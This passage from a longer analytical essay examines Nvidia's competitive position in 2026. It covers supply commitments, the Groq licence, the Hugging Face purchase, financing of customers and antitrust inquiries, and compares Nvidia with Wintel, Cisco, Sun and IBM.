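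The reservations have not protected Nvidia from the rise in memory prices. On the August call, though, its finance chief, Colette Kress, stressed its long relationships with all three big suppliers (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). The orders also encourage suppliers to build more factories, which rivals may later use. Apple's phone orders helped AMD this way by paying for TSMC's best processes.

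Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it has avoided most of the fixed costs that turned Intel's lost sales into losses. But its long-term purchase commitments bring some of those costs back, because it has to pay even if demand falls. This happened on a small scale in 2022, when demand for gaming cards collapsed. Nvidia took a charge of more than $1.2 billion, mainly for stock and supplies it no longer needed, and its gross margin fell from 65.5% to 43.5% in one quarter.

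If Nvidia did not need a quarter of the supplies it has committed to buy, it would still owe about $98 billion for them, one and a half times its net profit in the October quarter. It could probably renegotiate some contracts and use some of the parts in later products. The near-term risk looks small, because Nvidia expects shortages until at least January 2028. But Kerravala reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) that some of the supply agreements run to the end of the decade, well beyond any sales forecast Nvidia has given.

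### A new generation every year

Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation called Feynman in 2028. This pace makes delays damaging for companies that design their own chips, but it also requires a lot of engineering. Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion for the October quarter, up 57% from a year earlier but only 8% of revenue. AMD's entire data centre business had less than $9.2 billion in revenue in about the same period.

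Kerravala reports that hyperscalers took about a month to bring Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into production, half the time the previous generation took. Jon Peddie Research lists Google Cloud among the five cloud companies already running Vera Rubin racks, although Google sells a competing chip.

Kress became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, and Nvidia had not named a permanent successor when it reported its results on 17 November. Kerravala thinks Nvidia can keep its pace without Huang because it has thousands of engineers and a supply chain planned years ahead. That is plausible through 2028, since chips take years to design and the plan was made before he left. It is less clear who will decide what comes after Feynman.

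Frequent releases also make older chips less valuable. Kress said Vera Rubin could produce tokens at one thirty-fifth of the cost of Grace Blackwell Ultra, a system from the previous year. This is Nvidia's own figure and probably a favourable case, but even a fivefold improvement would make it hard for owners of the older system to compete on price with owners of the new one.

This hasn't mattered much yet, because computing power is so scarce that cloud companies can rent out old chips too. Nvidia tells lenders that its hardware is "durable", meaning it keeps earning money for years. If supply caught up with demand, the pace of new releases that protects Nvidia from rivals would reduce the value of the chips its customers had borrowed to buy.

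### Selling the rack, even with someone else's chip

Huang told investors in August that a gigawatt of data centre capacity had cost about $30 billion some five years earlier and now cost $60 billion. The share of that spending Nvidia could capture rose from 60% with Hopper to 67% with Vera Rubin, based on its revenue figures for the two. Nvidia raised that share by adding its own CPUs, several kinds of networking equipment and, most recently, a second type of accelerator. Its Grace CPU brought in more than $5 billion over the year to July, and Nvidia expects its CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028.

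A complete system is attractive to a company that lacks the engineers to put one together, but a hyperscaler has those engineers and may want only some of the parts. Nvidia introduced NVLink Fusion for these buyers in May 2025. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between the GPUs in a rack, and Fusion lets other companies build it into their own chips. A customer can connect its own CPU to Nvidia's GPUs, or put its own accelerator into a rack with Nvidia's CPUs and switches. In December 2025, Amazon said its Trainium4 chip would support NVLink Fusion.

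Suppose a rack costs $3 million, including $2 million for the accelerators. If a customer designs both its own accelerator and its own network, Nvidia loses the whole $3 million. With Fusion it might keep $1 million. But Fusion also saves the customer from developing a fast network, which is one of the harder parts of leaving Nvidia. If this persuades a customer that would have bought a full rack to design its own chip instead, Nvidia loses $2 million.

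Fusion therefore helps Nvidia most with customers such as Amazon, which were going to make their own chips anyway. Its value depends on NVLink staying ahead of open alternatives such as UALink, which AMD, Broadcom and several hyperscalers backed. Any member can build UALink into its chips without Nvidia's permission.

Amazon also still buys complete Nvidia systems. In August, Nvidia said Amazon would install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, along with Nvidia CPUs. That is more than the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips Amazon has disclosed, and each of the GPUs is several times as powerful as a Trainium2.

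### The Groq licence

In November 2025, *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it's showing cracks* (Tully, 2025) listed Groq, a start-up that designed an inference chip called the LPU, among the rivals beginning to win customers. Five weeks later Nvidia hired the start-up's founder, Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU before starting Groq.

The LPU keeps a model's parameters in memory on the chip. This memory is much faster than the memory stacks beside a GPU, so users get answers sooner, but Groq's first chip had only 230 megabytes of it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need more than 300 such chips.

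In the deal of 24 December 2025, Groq gave Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and Ross moved to Nvidia along with Groq's president and other employees. The deal was not legally an acquisition. Groq remained a separate company with a new chief executive and kept its cloud service. Press reports put the price at about $20 billion, almost three times what investors had valued the whole company at that September.

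Groq can still license its designs to AMD or anyone else, but it has lost many of the people who could improve them. The deal's structure also avoided the usual merger review, because US rules generally treat a licence as a purchase of assets only if it is exclusive. Nvidia had reason to avoid a review, having abandoned a $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it. The authorities can still challenge a deal that did not need prior approval.

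Nvidia announced full production of its first Groq-based rack, the Groq 3 LPX, eight months after the deal. Kress said it generated tokens nearly four times as fast as the next best system on one benchmark. Huang described it as an addition for services that can charge more for speed. It handles less total work and costs more per token, and he expected the vast majority of data centres to use only Vera Rubin. The purchase closed a gap in Nvidia's range, but other companies can still build fast inference chips, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño.

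### Hugging Face

*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced in September that Nvidia had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the company. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers publish and download open models, and it maintains software libraries for using them. It has more than 18 million users and hosts more than 3 million models.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, calculates that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million. It is also almost twice what Nvidia paid for Mellanox, the networking company that was previously its largest acquisition. But it equals only about 18 days of Nvidia's profit at its October rate, so the deal could be worthwhile even if Hugging Face never earned much.

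Nvidia is likely to gain influence over where developers start. Someone who downloads a model usually uses the example code and default settings that come with it. If these work best on Nvidia's chips, many small users will never try another. Nvidia could also use the site to see which models are becoming popular, early enough to tune its software for them.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to all models, clouds and chips, and wrote that "NVIDIA compute will not be required". This rules out the most blatant favouritism, but he did not promise equal treatment. Hugging Face could support every chip and still get each new model working on Nvidia's first, write the fastest code for them or make them the default option in a menu. He also set no end date, named no outside monitor, and did not say whether Nvidia's chip teams would see data about users of rival hardware. He made the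 promise in a blog post and left Nvidia ten weeks later.

Users have some protection, because an open model is a file that anyone can copy to another site. Stanciuc notes that neutrality is a big part of Hugging Face's appeal. If Nvidia openly favoured its own chips, Google, AMD and Amazon would have a strong reason to pay for a replacement. Subtle advantages are more likely to last, since few users would notice if a model ran well on AMD chips three weeks later than on Nvidia's.

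Nvidia's mid-November results still listed the purchase as an announced agreement, according to secwatch.observer. Companies normally have to notify the US antitrust authorities of a deal this size and wait before closing it. Hugging Face's revenue is probably too small to trigger an automatic review by the European Commission, but a member state may be able to refer the deal. In 2024 Italy referred Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares GPUs among users, and the Commission approved it without conditions.

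### Money for customers

Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories by August 2026. It put $30 billion into OpenAI early that year, instead of the $100 billion planned in 2025, and had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, counts $101 billion of equity across AI start-ups and small cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

Under the original OpenAI plan, as Tully describes it, Nvidia would invest $10 billion at each stage, OpenAI would find another $40 billion, and about $30 billion of the total would be spent on Nvidia's chips. At a 75% gross margin, those chips would cost Nvidia $7.5 billion, so it would make $12.5 billion after subtracting its investment, even if its shares in OpenAI became worthless. But if the shares did become worthless and OpenAI would have bought the same chips anyway, the investment would amount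 to a one-third discount on the chips.

Smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators, often called neoclouds, usually need help borrowing. A bank may refuse to lend for a data centre until a reliable customer has agreed to rent it for years. In 2025 Nvidia promised to buy any capacity that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, could not rent to others, up to $6.3 billion.

Nvidia has since turned this into a standard arrangement. Suppose it guarantees a neocloud $1 billion a year for part of a new data centre. If the neocloud rents that part for $1.5 billion, Nvidia pays nothing and takes an agreed share of the extra $500 million, on top of what it earned by selling the chips. If nobody rents it, Nvidia pays up to $1 billion a year. Kress said neoclouds would have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier.

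The largest guarantee is for OpenAI. GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* puts it at up to $105 billion in credit support for a campus in Ohio. The first 4.25 gigawatts could hold about 1.5 million GPUs, worth $170 billion to Nvidia by its own estimate for Vera Rubin. Nvidia also expects several upgrades over 20 years. In return for its support, Nvidia secured a promise that the site would host only its computing equipment, so OpenAI will have to install its Jalapeño chips elsewhere.

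Nvidia is also providing credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts at a second laboratory, which it has not named. Six investment firms, including Apollo and Blackstone, have agreed to set up financing platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion for AI laboratories from other investors. Some buyers now get longer to pay. Tunguz notes that customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the July quarter, up from 45.

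### Whether Nvidia is buying its own demand

Jay Goldberg, an analyst quoted by Tully, says "Nvidia is buying demand here." Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management worries that the customers Nvidia supports are getting weaker and taking on more debt. Tunguz links the longer payment times to a need to fund buyers other than the hyperscalers. Hyperscalers' purchases grew 13% in the July quarter, while other customers' purchases grew 25%.

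Nvidia answers that the laboratories have plenty of paying customers but lack the credit history to sign 20-year contracts. It also argues that its risk is limited because it can move its chips to another customer if one fails. Unlike Tunguz, Kress attributed the longer payment times to large orders from customers with good credit. The October results also weaken Tunguz's argument about hyperscalers, whose purchases rose about 23% from the previous quarter to $60.1 billion, slightly faster than other data centre sales.

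Another explanation, from a person involved in AI infrastructure who spoke to Tully, is that Huang feared hyperscalers would eventually use their size and their own chips to force Nvidia's prices down. By helping OpenAI and CoreWeave build capacity, Nvidia created large customers that compete with the hyperscalers. Nvidia could not make enough chips in 2026, and in a shortage financing mostly changes who gets them. This explanation therefore fits better than the idea that Nvidia had to pay people to take its chips.

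The shortage is not completely independent evidence, though, because some of the orders Nvidia can't fill come from companies it finances. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) presented the forecast of 70% growth as a reply to critics of "circular financing". But Kress said on the same call that laboratories needing Nvidia's financial support would provide roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. If half of those sales disappeared and nobody else took the chips, growth would fall from the 75% Nvidia now forecasts to about 53%, which Nvidia could absorb if it lost nothing else.

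The greater danger is that Nvidia would suffer several losses at once. If AI companies earned less than they expected, they would order fewer chips and some would stop paying rent. Nvidia would have to honour its guarantees while paying for supplies for chips it could no longer sell. Nvidia says it could repossess or redirect the used GPUs, but they would compete with its new ones. Supply commitments make up $390 billion of the $540 billion total that Shilov reports. The remaining $150 billion or so consists of other promises, many of them to customers.

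Tully distinguishes Nvidia's financing from that of Lucent and Nortel, telecoms equipment makers that lent money around 2000 to customers who were stockpiling equipment they did not use. Nvidia says cloud companies are all using its chips fully. That is a real difference, and a fall in the share of chips in use would be an early sign that it was disappearing.

### Antitrust inquiries

Some of these defences could attract the kind of antitrust case that Microsoft and Intel faced. The US Department of Justice took responsibility for examining Nvidia in 2024. According to press reports, officials were asking whether Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalised customers who also bought from others. Nvidia denied a report that it had received a subpoena and said it wins on merit. By early 2026 the department had not announced a case.

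During a shortage, a supplier can punish disloyal customers by delivering their orders late instead of withholding rebates. Ross, who then ran Groq, said in 2024 that some buyers feared Nvidia would do this if it learned they were talking to a rival. Nvidia says it allocates chips fairly. A regulator would need internal records to tell whether a late delivery was a punishment or a result of the shortage.

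French officials searched Nvidia's offices in 2023, and Reuters reported the next year that they were preparing charges. In late 2024, the European Commission asked Nvidia's customers whether the company tied GPU sales to purchases of its networking equipment. That question has since become more important because Nvidia now sells most of its GPUs in complete racks. Neither inquiry had produced a public decision against the company by early 2026. Regulators could also reasonably investigate the exclusive site in Ohio, although one campus is a small part of the market.

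China has gone furthest in acting against Nvidia. When its regulator approved the Mellanox purchase in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, found preliminarily in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law, and then continued investigating. Nvidia could hardly have supplied its best chips to Chinese customers without breaking US export rules. Chinese law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's sales in the previous year. If the regulator counted only Nvidia's $19.7 billion of revenue from Chinese companies, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, less than half of what the H20 restriction cost Nvidia in a single quarter.

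## What the Wintel comparison predicts for Nvidia, checked against the cases

Some of Nvidia's differences from Microsoft and Intel make its customers easier to keep, while others make them harder to keep. The last column shows how each difference affects Nvidia.

| | Wintel in the 1990s | Nvidia in 2026 | Effect on Nvidia's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Two companies that fought over the profit | One company | Stronger |
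| Buyers | Millions of households and offices | Hyperscalers provide 56% of data centre revenue | Weaker |
| Software | Binaries that buyers could not adapt | The largest buyers have their own source code | Weaker |
| Compatible second source | AMD, for processors | None | Stronger |
| Manufacturing | Intel's own factories | TSMC, which also supplies Nvidia's rivals | Weaker, but less risky |
| Life of the product | Programs lasted for decades | Engineers rewrite the fastest kernels almost every generation | Weaker |
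| Growth of the market | PC sales grew 15–20% a year | Computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year | Stronger while it lasts |

Nvidia has no partner like Microsoft that would gain from cheaper chips, but it still shares the profit from each rack with its suppliers. In Cournot's terms, the three big memory makers sell a complement that Nvidia can't do without, and their price rises are lowering Nvidia's margin.

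The buyers' size and access to source code reinforce each other, because a company that can rewrite its software gains more by doing so if it buys many chips. Nvidia (2026) reported that three direct customers provided 44% of its revenue in the half-year to July, although some of them may be manufacturers that build servers for others. According to FactSet's transcript of the August earnings call, Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers to invest $1.3 trillion in 2027. A 1% saving on that would be $13 billion, enough to design 13 chips at the $1 billion each assumed earlier.

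Intel's factories gave it an advantage that its rivals could not buy, until those factories fell behind. Nvidia has no such advantage because it and most of its rivals use TSMC to make their chips, but a technical failure at TSMC would hurt those rivals too. SiliconANGLE points to the danger of a Chinese takeover of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its chips. Wintel never faced that danger on this scale.

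Fast market growth helps Nvidia because the company can lose share and still sell more every year. It also helps rivals, who can grow by supplying new data centres without replacing any Nvidia chips.

### Six predictions

If Nvidia's position develops as Wintel's did, six things should happen.

| Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better hardware without the software loses | Borne out, though software is becoming less of an obstacle |
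| A second source takes share slowly and restrains prices | Undecided: AMD's gains are slow, but its effect on prices is unclear |
| Erosion starts where old software does not matter | Borne out |
| The largest buyers build their own chips | Borne out |
| Profit outlasts the loss of growth | Undecided: Nvidia is still growing |
| A missed product generation opens the door to rivals | Undecided: Nvidia has not missed one |

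The successful predictions are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the results came before the events that suggested the predictions. Google installed its first TPU in 2015, three years before Amazon offered Graviton and five before Apple's M1. Prices and profits will be a harder test of the comparison, and all three undecided predictions either concern those or depend on events that haven't happened yet.

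### Hardware, software and the second source

DEC's Alpha was faster than Intel's chips but ran too few programs. AMD's MI300X had a similar problem in 2024. Its rated speed was about a third higher than that of Nvidia's H100, but its software made it slower for training. Google, Amazon and OpenAI also fit the pattern that a chip needs software to compete, because each supplied software along with its chip.

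*Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing* argues that Nvidia's challengers have a harder task than the RISC companies did. It estimates that moving a leading model's training to other chips, and checking that the model still learns as well, takes several years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Even at that price, the largest buyers could afford to switch chips. If porting cost $500 million and the new chips saved 20% for three years, a buyer that spent more than about $833 million a year on accelerators would come out ahead. Hyperscalers spend many times that. The years of delay would matter more to them than the cost, but AI models that write kernels have already shortened the delay for inference.

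Portable software has also failed when it was slow. Apple started OpenCL in 2008 as an open way to program graphics chips from any maker, including Nvidia. But according to *Deep Moats*, OpenCL's hand-written kernels were always slower than CUDA's on Nvidia hardware. The essay argues that Triton has a better chance because its compiler adapts the code to each chip, which has reduced the gap to less than 10%.

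The Wintel comparison predicted AMD's slow start against Nvidia well. AMD took more than four years after launching EPYC to reach 11% of the x86 server market. Nearly three years after the MI300X went on sale, AMD accounted for less than 4% of its and Nvidia's combined data centre accelerator revenue, although Nvidia's figure includes networking.

The effect on prices is harder to judge. Goettler and Gordon estimate that Intel would have charged 50% more without AMD, but AMD's chips ran the same programs as Intel's. AMD's accelerators lack that compatibility with Nvidia's and are in short supply, and Nvidia is raising its prices. The prediction about prices will have failed if Nvidia's margin is still above 70% once supply has caught up with demand and AMD has more than 10% of the market.

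### Where the losses begin

Intel lost phones first, because nobody expected a phone to run Windows programs. It then lost cloud servers, whose owners could recompile their software. Nvidia has also lost business first where switching was easiest. Google never depended on CUDA for its own models, and Amazon moved most of Bedrock's inference to Trainium without asking customers to change any code. Chinese companies also moved inference to Ascend before training, although their government gave them little choice about leaving Nvidia.

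CUDA's older programs would matter even less if AI moved to different machines, just as x86's older programs mattered less when computing moved to phones. *Deep Moats* suggests AI could move in this way if more of its work ran on phones, robots and other devices outside data centres, or if researchers adopted a type of model that ran poorly on GPUs.

Nvidia's sales show no sign of a move away from data centres. Its revenue from edge computing, which covers devices outside data centres, grew 42% in the year to October, while data centre revenue grew 110%, according to secwatch.observer. Edge computing's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from about 10% to 7%. But an AI boom on phones would not show up in these figures, because Nvidia sells almost nothing for phones.

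Google, Amazon and OpenAI have all designed their own chips, as Apple did. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE argued that TPUs had reached a ceiling because Google made too few of them to improve as fast as Nvidia and would have trouble connecting them at very large scale. Since then, Google has begun selling TPU systems, and Broadcom's TPU shipments have doubled in a single quarter. *Deep Moats* argued that the challengers were too divided to threaten Nvidia, partly because Google and Amazon offered their chips only in their own clouds, which is no longer true of Google.

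If custom chips were replacing Nvidia's, its sales to hyperscalers should grow more slowly than its sales to everyone else, and they have. Growth rates reported by secwatch.observer imply that in the October quarter, sales to hyperscalers rose about 71% from a year earlier, while other data centre sales rose 195%. Three months earlier, the gap was narrower, with growth of 102% and 138%.

The widening gap has other explanations. Hyperscalers rent capacity from smaller cloud companies, and Nvidia counts the chips in those data centres as sales to the smaller companies. Nvidia also said in August that hyperscalers' purchases would grow faster once it could make more Vera Rubin systems. It expects its total revenue to grow 75% in fiscal 2028, while the five largest hyperscalers' investment is expected to grow about 63% in 2027. Nvidia therefore does not appear to be losing its share of data centre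 budgets, though higher prices and other customers account for part of its growth.

Hyperscalers have also stayed with Nvidia after building their own chips. Apple replaced Intel's processors in every Mac because it controlled the whole product. Amazon added Graviton but kept renting out Intel and AMD servers to customers who wanted them, and it is likewise offering Trainium alongside Nvidia's GPUs.

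### After growth ends

Intel's revenue growth slowed to an average of about 4% a year after 2011, but its operating profit did not peak until 2020. Nvidia's revenue has just doubled in a year, so nobody can yet test whether its profits would last as long after growth slows, though there is reason to think they would fall sooner.

Most PC buyers in the 2000s were replacing an old machine, so Intel could sell about as many chips every year even if the number of PCs in use stopped rising. Most of Nvidia's chips go into new capacity. Suppose its customers own 100 racks and want 200 a year later. If they also replace a fifth of the old ones, they would buy 120 racks that year. If they then decided that 200 was enough, they would need only 40 replacements the next year, and Nvidia's sales would fall by two thirds even if it hadn't lost a customer.

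Nvidia could survive a large fall in revenue better than Intel did, because it owns no factories. Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion and an operating profit of $77.5 billion for the October quarter. If revenue halved and the gross margin stayed at 75%, operating profit would drop to about $34 billion, before any charge for supplies Nvidia no longer needed.

A missed generation hurt Intel badly because AMD had a good alternative and TSMC could make it. Nvidia has met its latest target. It expected Vera Rubin to provide about 20% of data centre revenue in the October quarter, and the $20 billion that Shilov reports is 19%. Rubin's memory had delayed production earlier, but rivals were too short of chips to take much advantage. A late product would hurt Nvidia more in a year when buyers could get an alternative.

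Nvidia could also lose its lead without missing a launch if its yearly improvements became smaller, because a rival chip that arrived late would then be at less of a disadvantage. SiliconANGLE attributes the success of AMD's server processors and Amazon's Graviton partly to x86 having matured, which gave rivals time to catch up.

CBS News' *Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rival companies* (2026) cites industry experts who think Huang's resignation gives competitors an opportunity. Kress says the company's plans are on track, but those plans were made under Huang. *Deep Moats* describes a different kind of failure at DEC, which spent a billion dollars on the VAX 9000, a large computer meant to protect its old business, while customers moved to smaller machines. Nvidia has so far been willing to sell products that differ from its GPUs, including Groq's LPU, but Huang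 made that decision.

### How share can fall while profit rises

Nvidia's gross profit from data centres is the size of the market multiplied by its share and its gross margin. The illustrative figures below start from data centre revenue of about $430 billion a year, four times that of the October quarter, and an assumed market share of 80%.

| | Today | Market doubles | Market stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
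| Size of the market | $538 billion | $1,075 billion | $538 billion |
| Nvidia's share | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Nvidia's revenue | $430 billion | $645 billion | $323 billion |
| Gross margin | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| Gross profit | $323 billion | $387 billion | $194 billion |

With the same losses of share and margin, gross profit rises by 20% if the market doubles and falls by 40% if the market stays flat. The market has to grow by two thirds for gross profit to stay the same.

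The market would probably have time to grow enough to make up for Nvidia's lower share and margin. Intel lost a little under four percentage points of the server market a year to AMD. At that rate, Nvidia would take about five years to fall from 80% to 60%, and the market would need to grow by only 11% a year to compensate. But a few hyperscalers could move faster than thousands of server buyers did, and a price war could reduce the margin within a year.

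If production costs per unit stay the same, a drop in margin from 75% to 60% means that prices have fallen by 37.5%. In the example where the market doubles, Nvidia would therefore have to ship 2.4 times as much equipment to earn 20% more gross profit.

### Cisco and a fall in demand

Cisco made most of the routers and switches that carried internet traffic in 2000. Customers wanted more equipment than it could deliver, so it promised to buy large quantities of parts. Then many telecoms and internet companies ran out of money. Cisco's revenue fell from $6.7 billion in the quarter ending January 2001 to $4.7 billion in the next, and it wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory.

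Cisco's customers had not gone to a rival. Its gross margin was about 70% in fiscal 2003, higher than before the crash, and its annual revenue passed the old peak in fiscal 2005. Its share price, however, did not return to its March 2000 high until December 2025.

Wintel's history offers little precedent for a fall like this, since worldwide PC sales dropped by only a few per cent in 2001. If Nvidia follows Cisco, its revenue could collapse even while it keeps its market share and its hold on developers. Cisco's write-off was about a third of its best quarter's revenue. A write-off of the same proportion at Nvidia would be $39 billion, or a tenth of its supply commitments, which have more than tripled since April.

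Some of Nvidia's other assets would lose value at the same time, and some of its commitments would cost it more. Customers owed it $63 billion in July, according to Tunguz. Its quarterly filing lists $99 billion of equity investments and $36 billion of agreements to pay for cloud capacity that its partners can't rent to anyone else. Of its $141 billion in pre-tax profit for the half-year, $24 billion was "other income", which would normally include gains on investments. Those gains could turn into losses if AI companies' values fell.

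Cisco's experience makes Nvidia's backlog less reassuring, because Cisco was short of supply too. To be sure of getting enough, some customers had ordered more than they needed, and the extra orders disappeared when deliveries caught up. Nvidia also warns in its filing that customers may postpone purchases if they lack money or finished data centres.

Many of Cisco's customers were new companies that relied on borrowed money, whereas most of Nvidia's hyperscale customers are very profitable. The comparison with Cisco therefore fits neoclouds and AI laboratories better than it fits Microsoft or Amazon. But hyperscalers could also cut their orders sharply if AI services earned less than expected.

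### Sun and cheap standard hardware

Sun Microsystems sold servers with its own SPARC processors and its own version of the Unix operating system. The crash that hit Cisco also hit Sun, whose revenue fell from $18.2 billion in fiscal 2001 to $11.4 billion in fiscal 2003 and, unlike Cisco's, never recovered. When customers resumed buying servers, many chose cheap x86 machines running Linux, a free alternative to Unix. *Deep Moats* describes companies replacing $500,000 Sun servers with $5,000 Linux ones. Oracle bought Sun in 2010.

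If Nvidia follows Sun, customers of every size will leave, not just those that can afford to design their own chips, and high margins will disappear across the market. Wintel's history suggests a slower loss that begins with the largest buyers. Intel supplied the cheap standard hardware that displaced Sun's.

*Deep Moats* compares Triton with Linux because both make software less dependent on one company's machines. But the comparison doesn't extend to hardware. Linux users could buy nearly identical x86 servers from many companies, and PC buyers had already paid for much of the processors' development. AI accelerators have no common standard like x86. TPUs, Trainium, Ascend and AMD's GPUs all need different kernels, and SiliconANGLE argues that Nvidia itself has the advantage of volume.

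AI-written kernels could make a common standard less necessary. If an agent can adapt a program to any chip in a few days, buyers can treat incompatible chips as interchangeable and choose the cheapest. Sun's history would then be a much better guide to Nvidia's future. Two early signs would be small companies moving between several suppliers' chips without the chip makers' help, and Nvidia having to match the lowest price. Neither had happened on a large scale by December 2026.

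### IBM and a lasting niche

In 2024 SiliconANGLE compared Nvidia with IBM, whose mainframes dominated business computing in the 1960s and 1970s. Companies wrote their programs for a particular manufacturer's machine, so leaving IBM meant rewriting them. Honeywell, Sperry Univac and other rivals faded, and most of the programs written for their machines disappeared too.

Smaller computers eventually took most of IBM's market, and the company lost about $8 billion in 1993. But many banks, airlines and governments kept using its mainframes, because replacing old programs that worked was expensive and risky. Other companies had made compatible mainframes since the 1970s, but the main ones quit around 2000, leaving IBM with almost the whole niche. IBM introduced a new mainframe, the z17, in 2025, more than sixty years after the System/360 that began the line.

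Intel's share and margin both fell as AMD took its customers. If Nvidia followed IBM instead, it would keep a small group of customers and charge them high prices long after most new AI work had gone elsewhere. The customers most likely to stay are companies with specialised CUDA programs that they rarely change, such as simulations for designing cars or software for making chips. Large AI laboratories are unlikely to stay because they often replace their models and kernels.

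The niche might not be very large. In August, Nvidia said carmakers had bought $8 billion of its products for their own sites over the previous year, and that another $7 billion had come from finance, manufacturing and health care combined. Those four industries provided about 5% of its revenue, though their $15 billion was slightly less than Nvidia's entire revenue in the year to January 2021, before the AI boom began.
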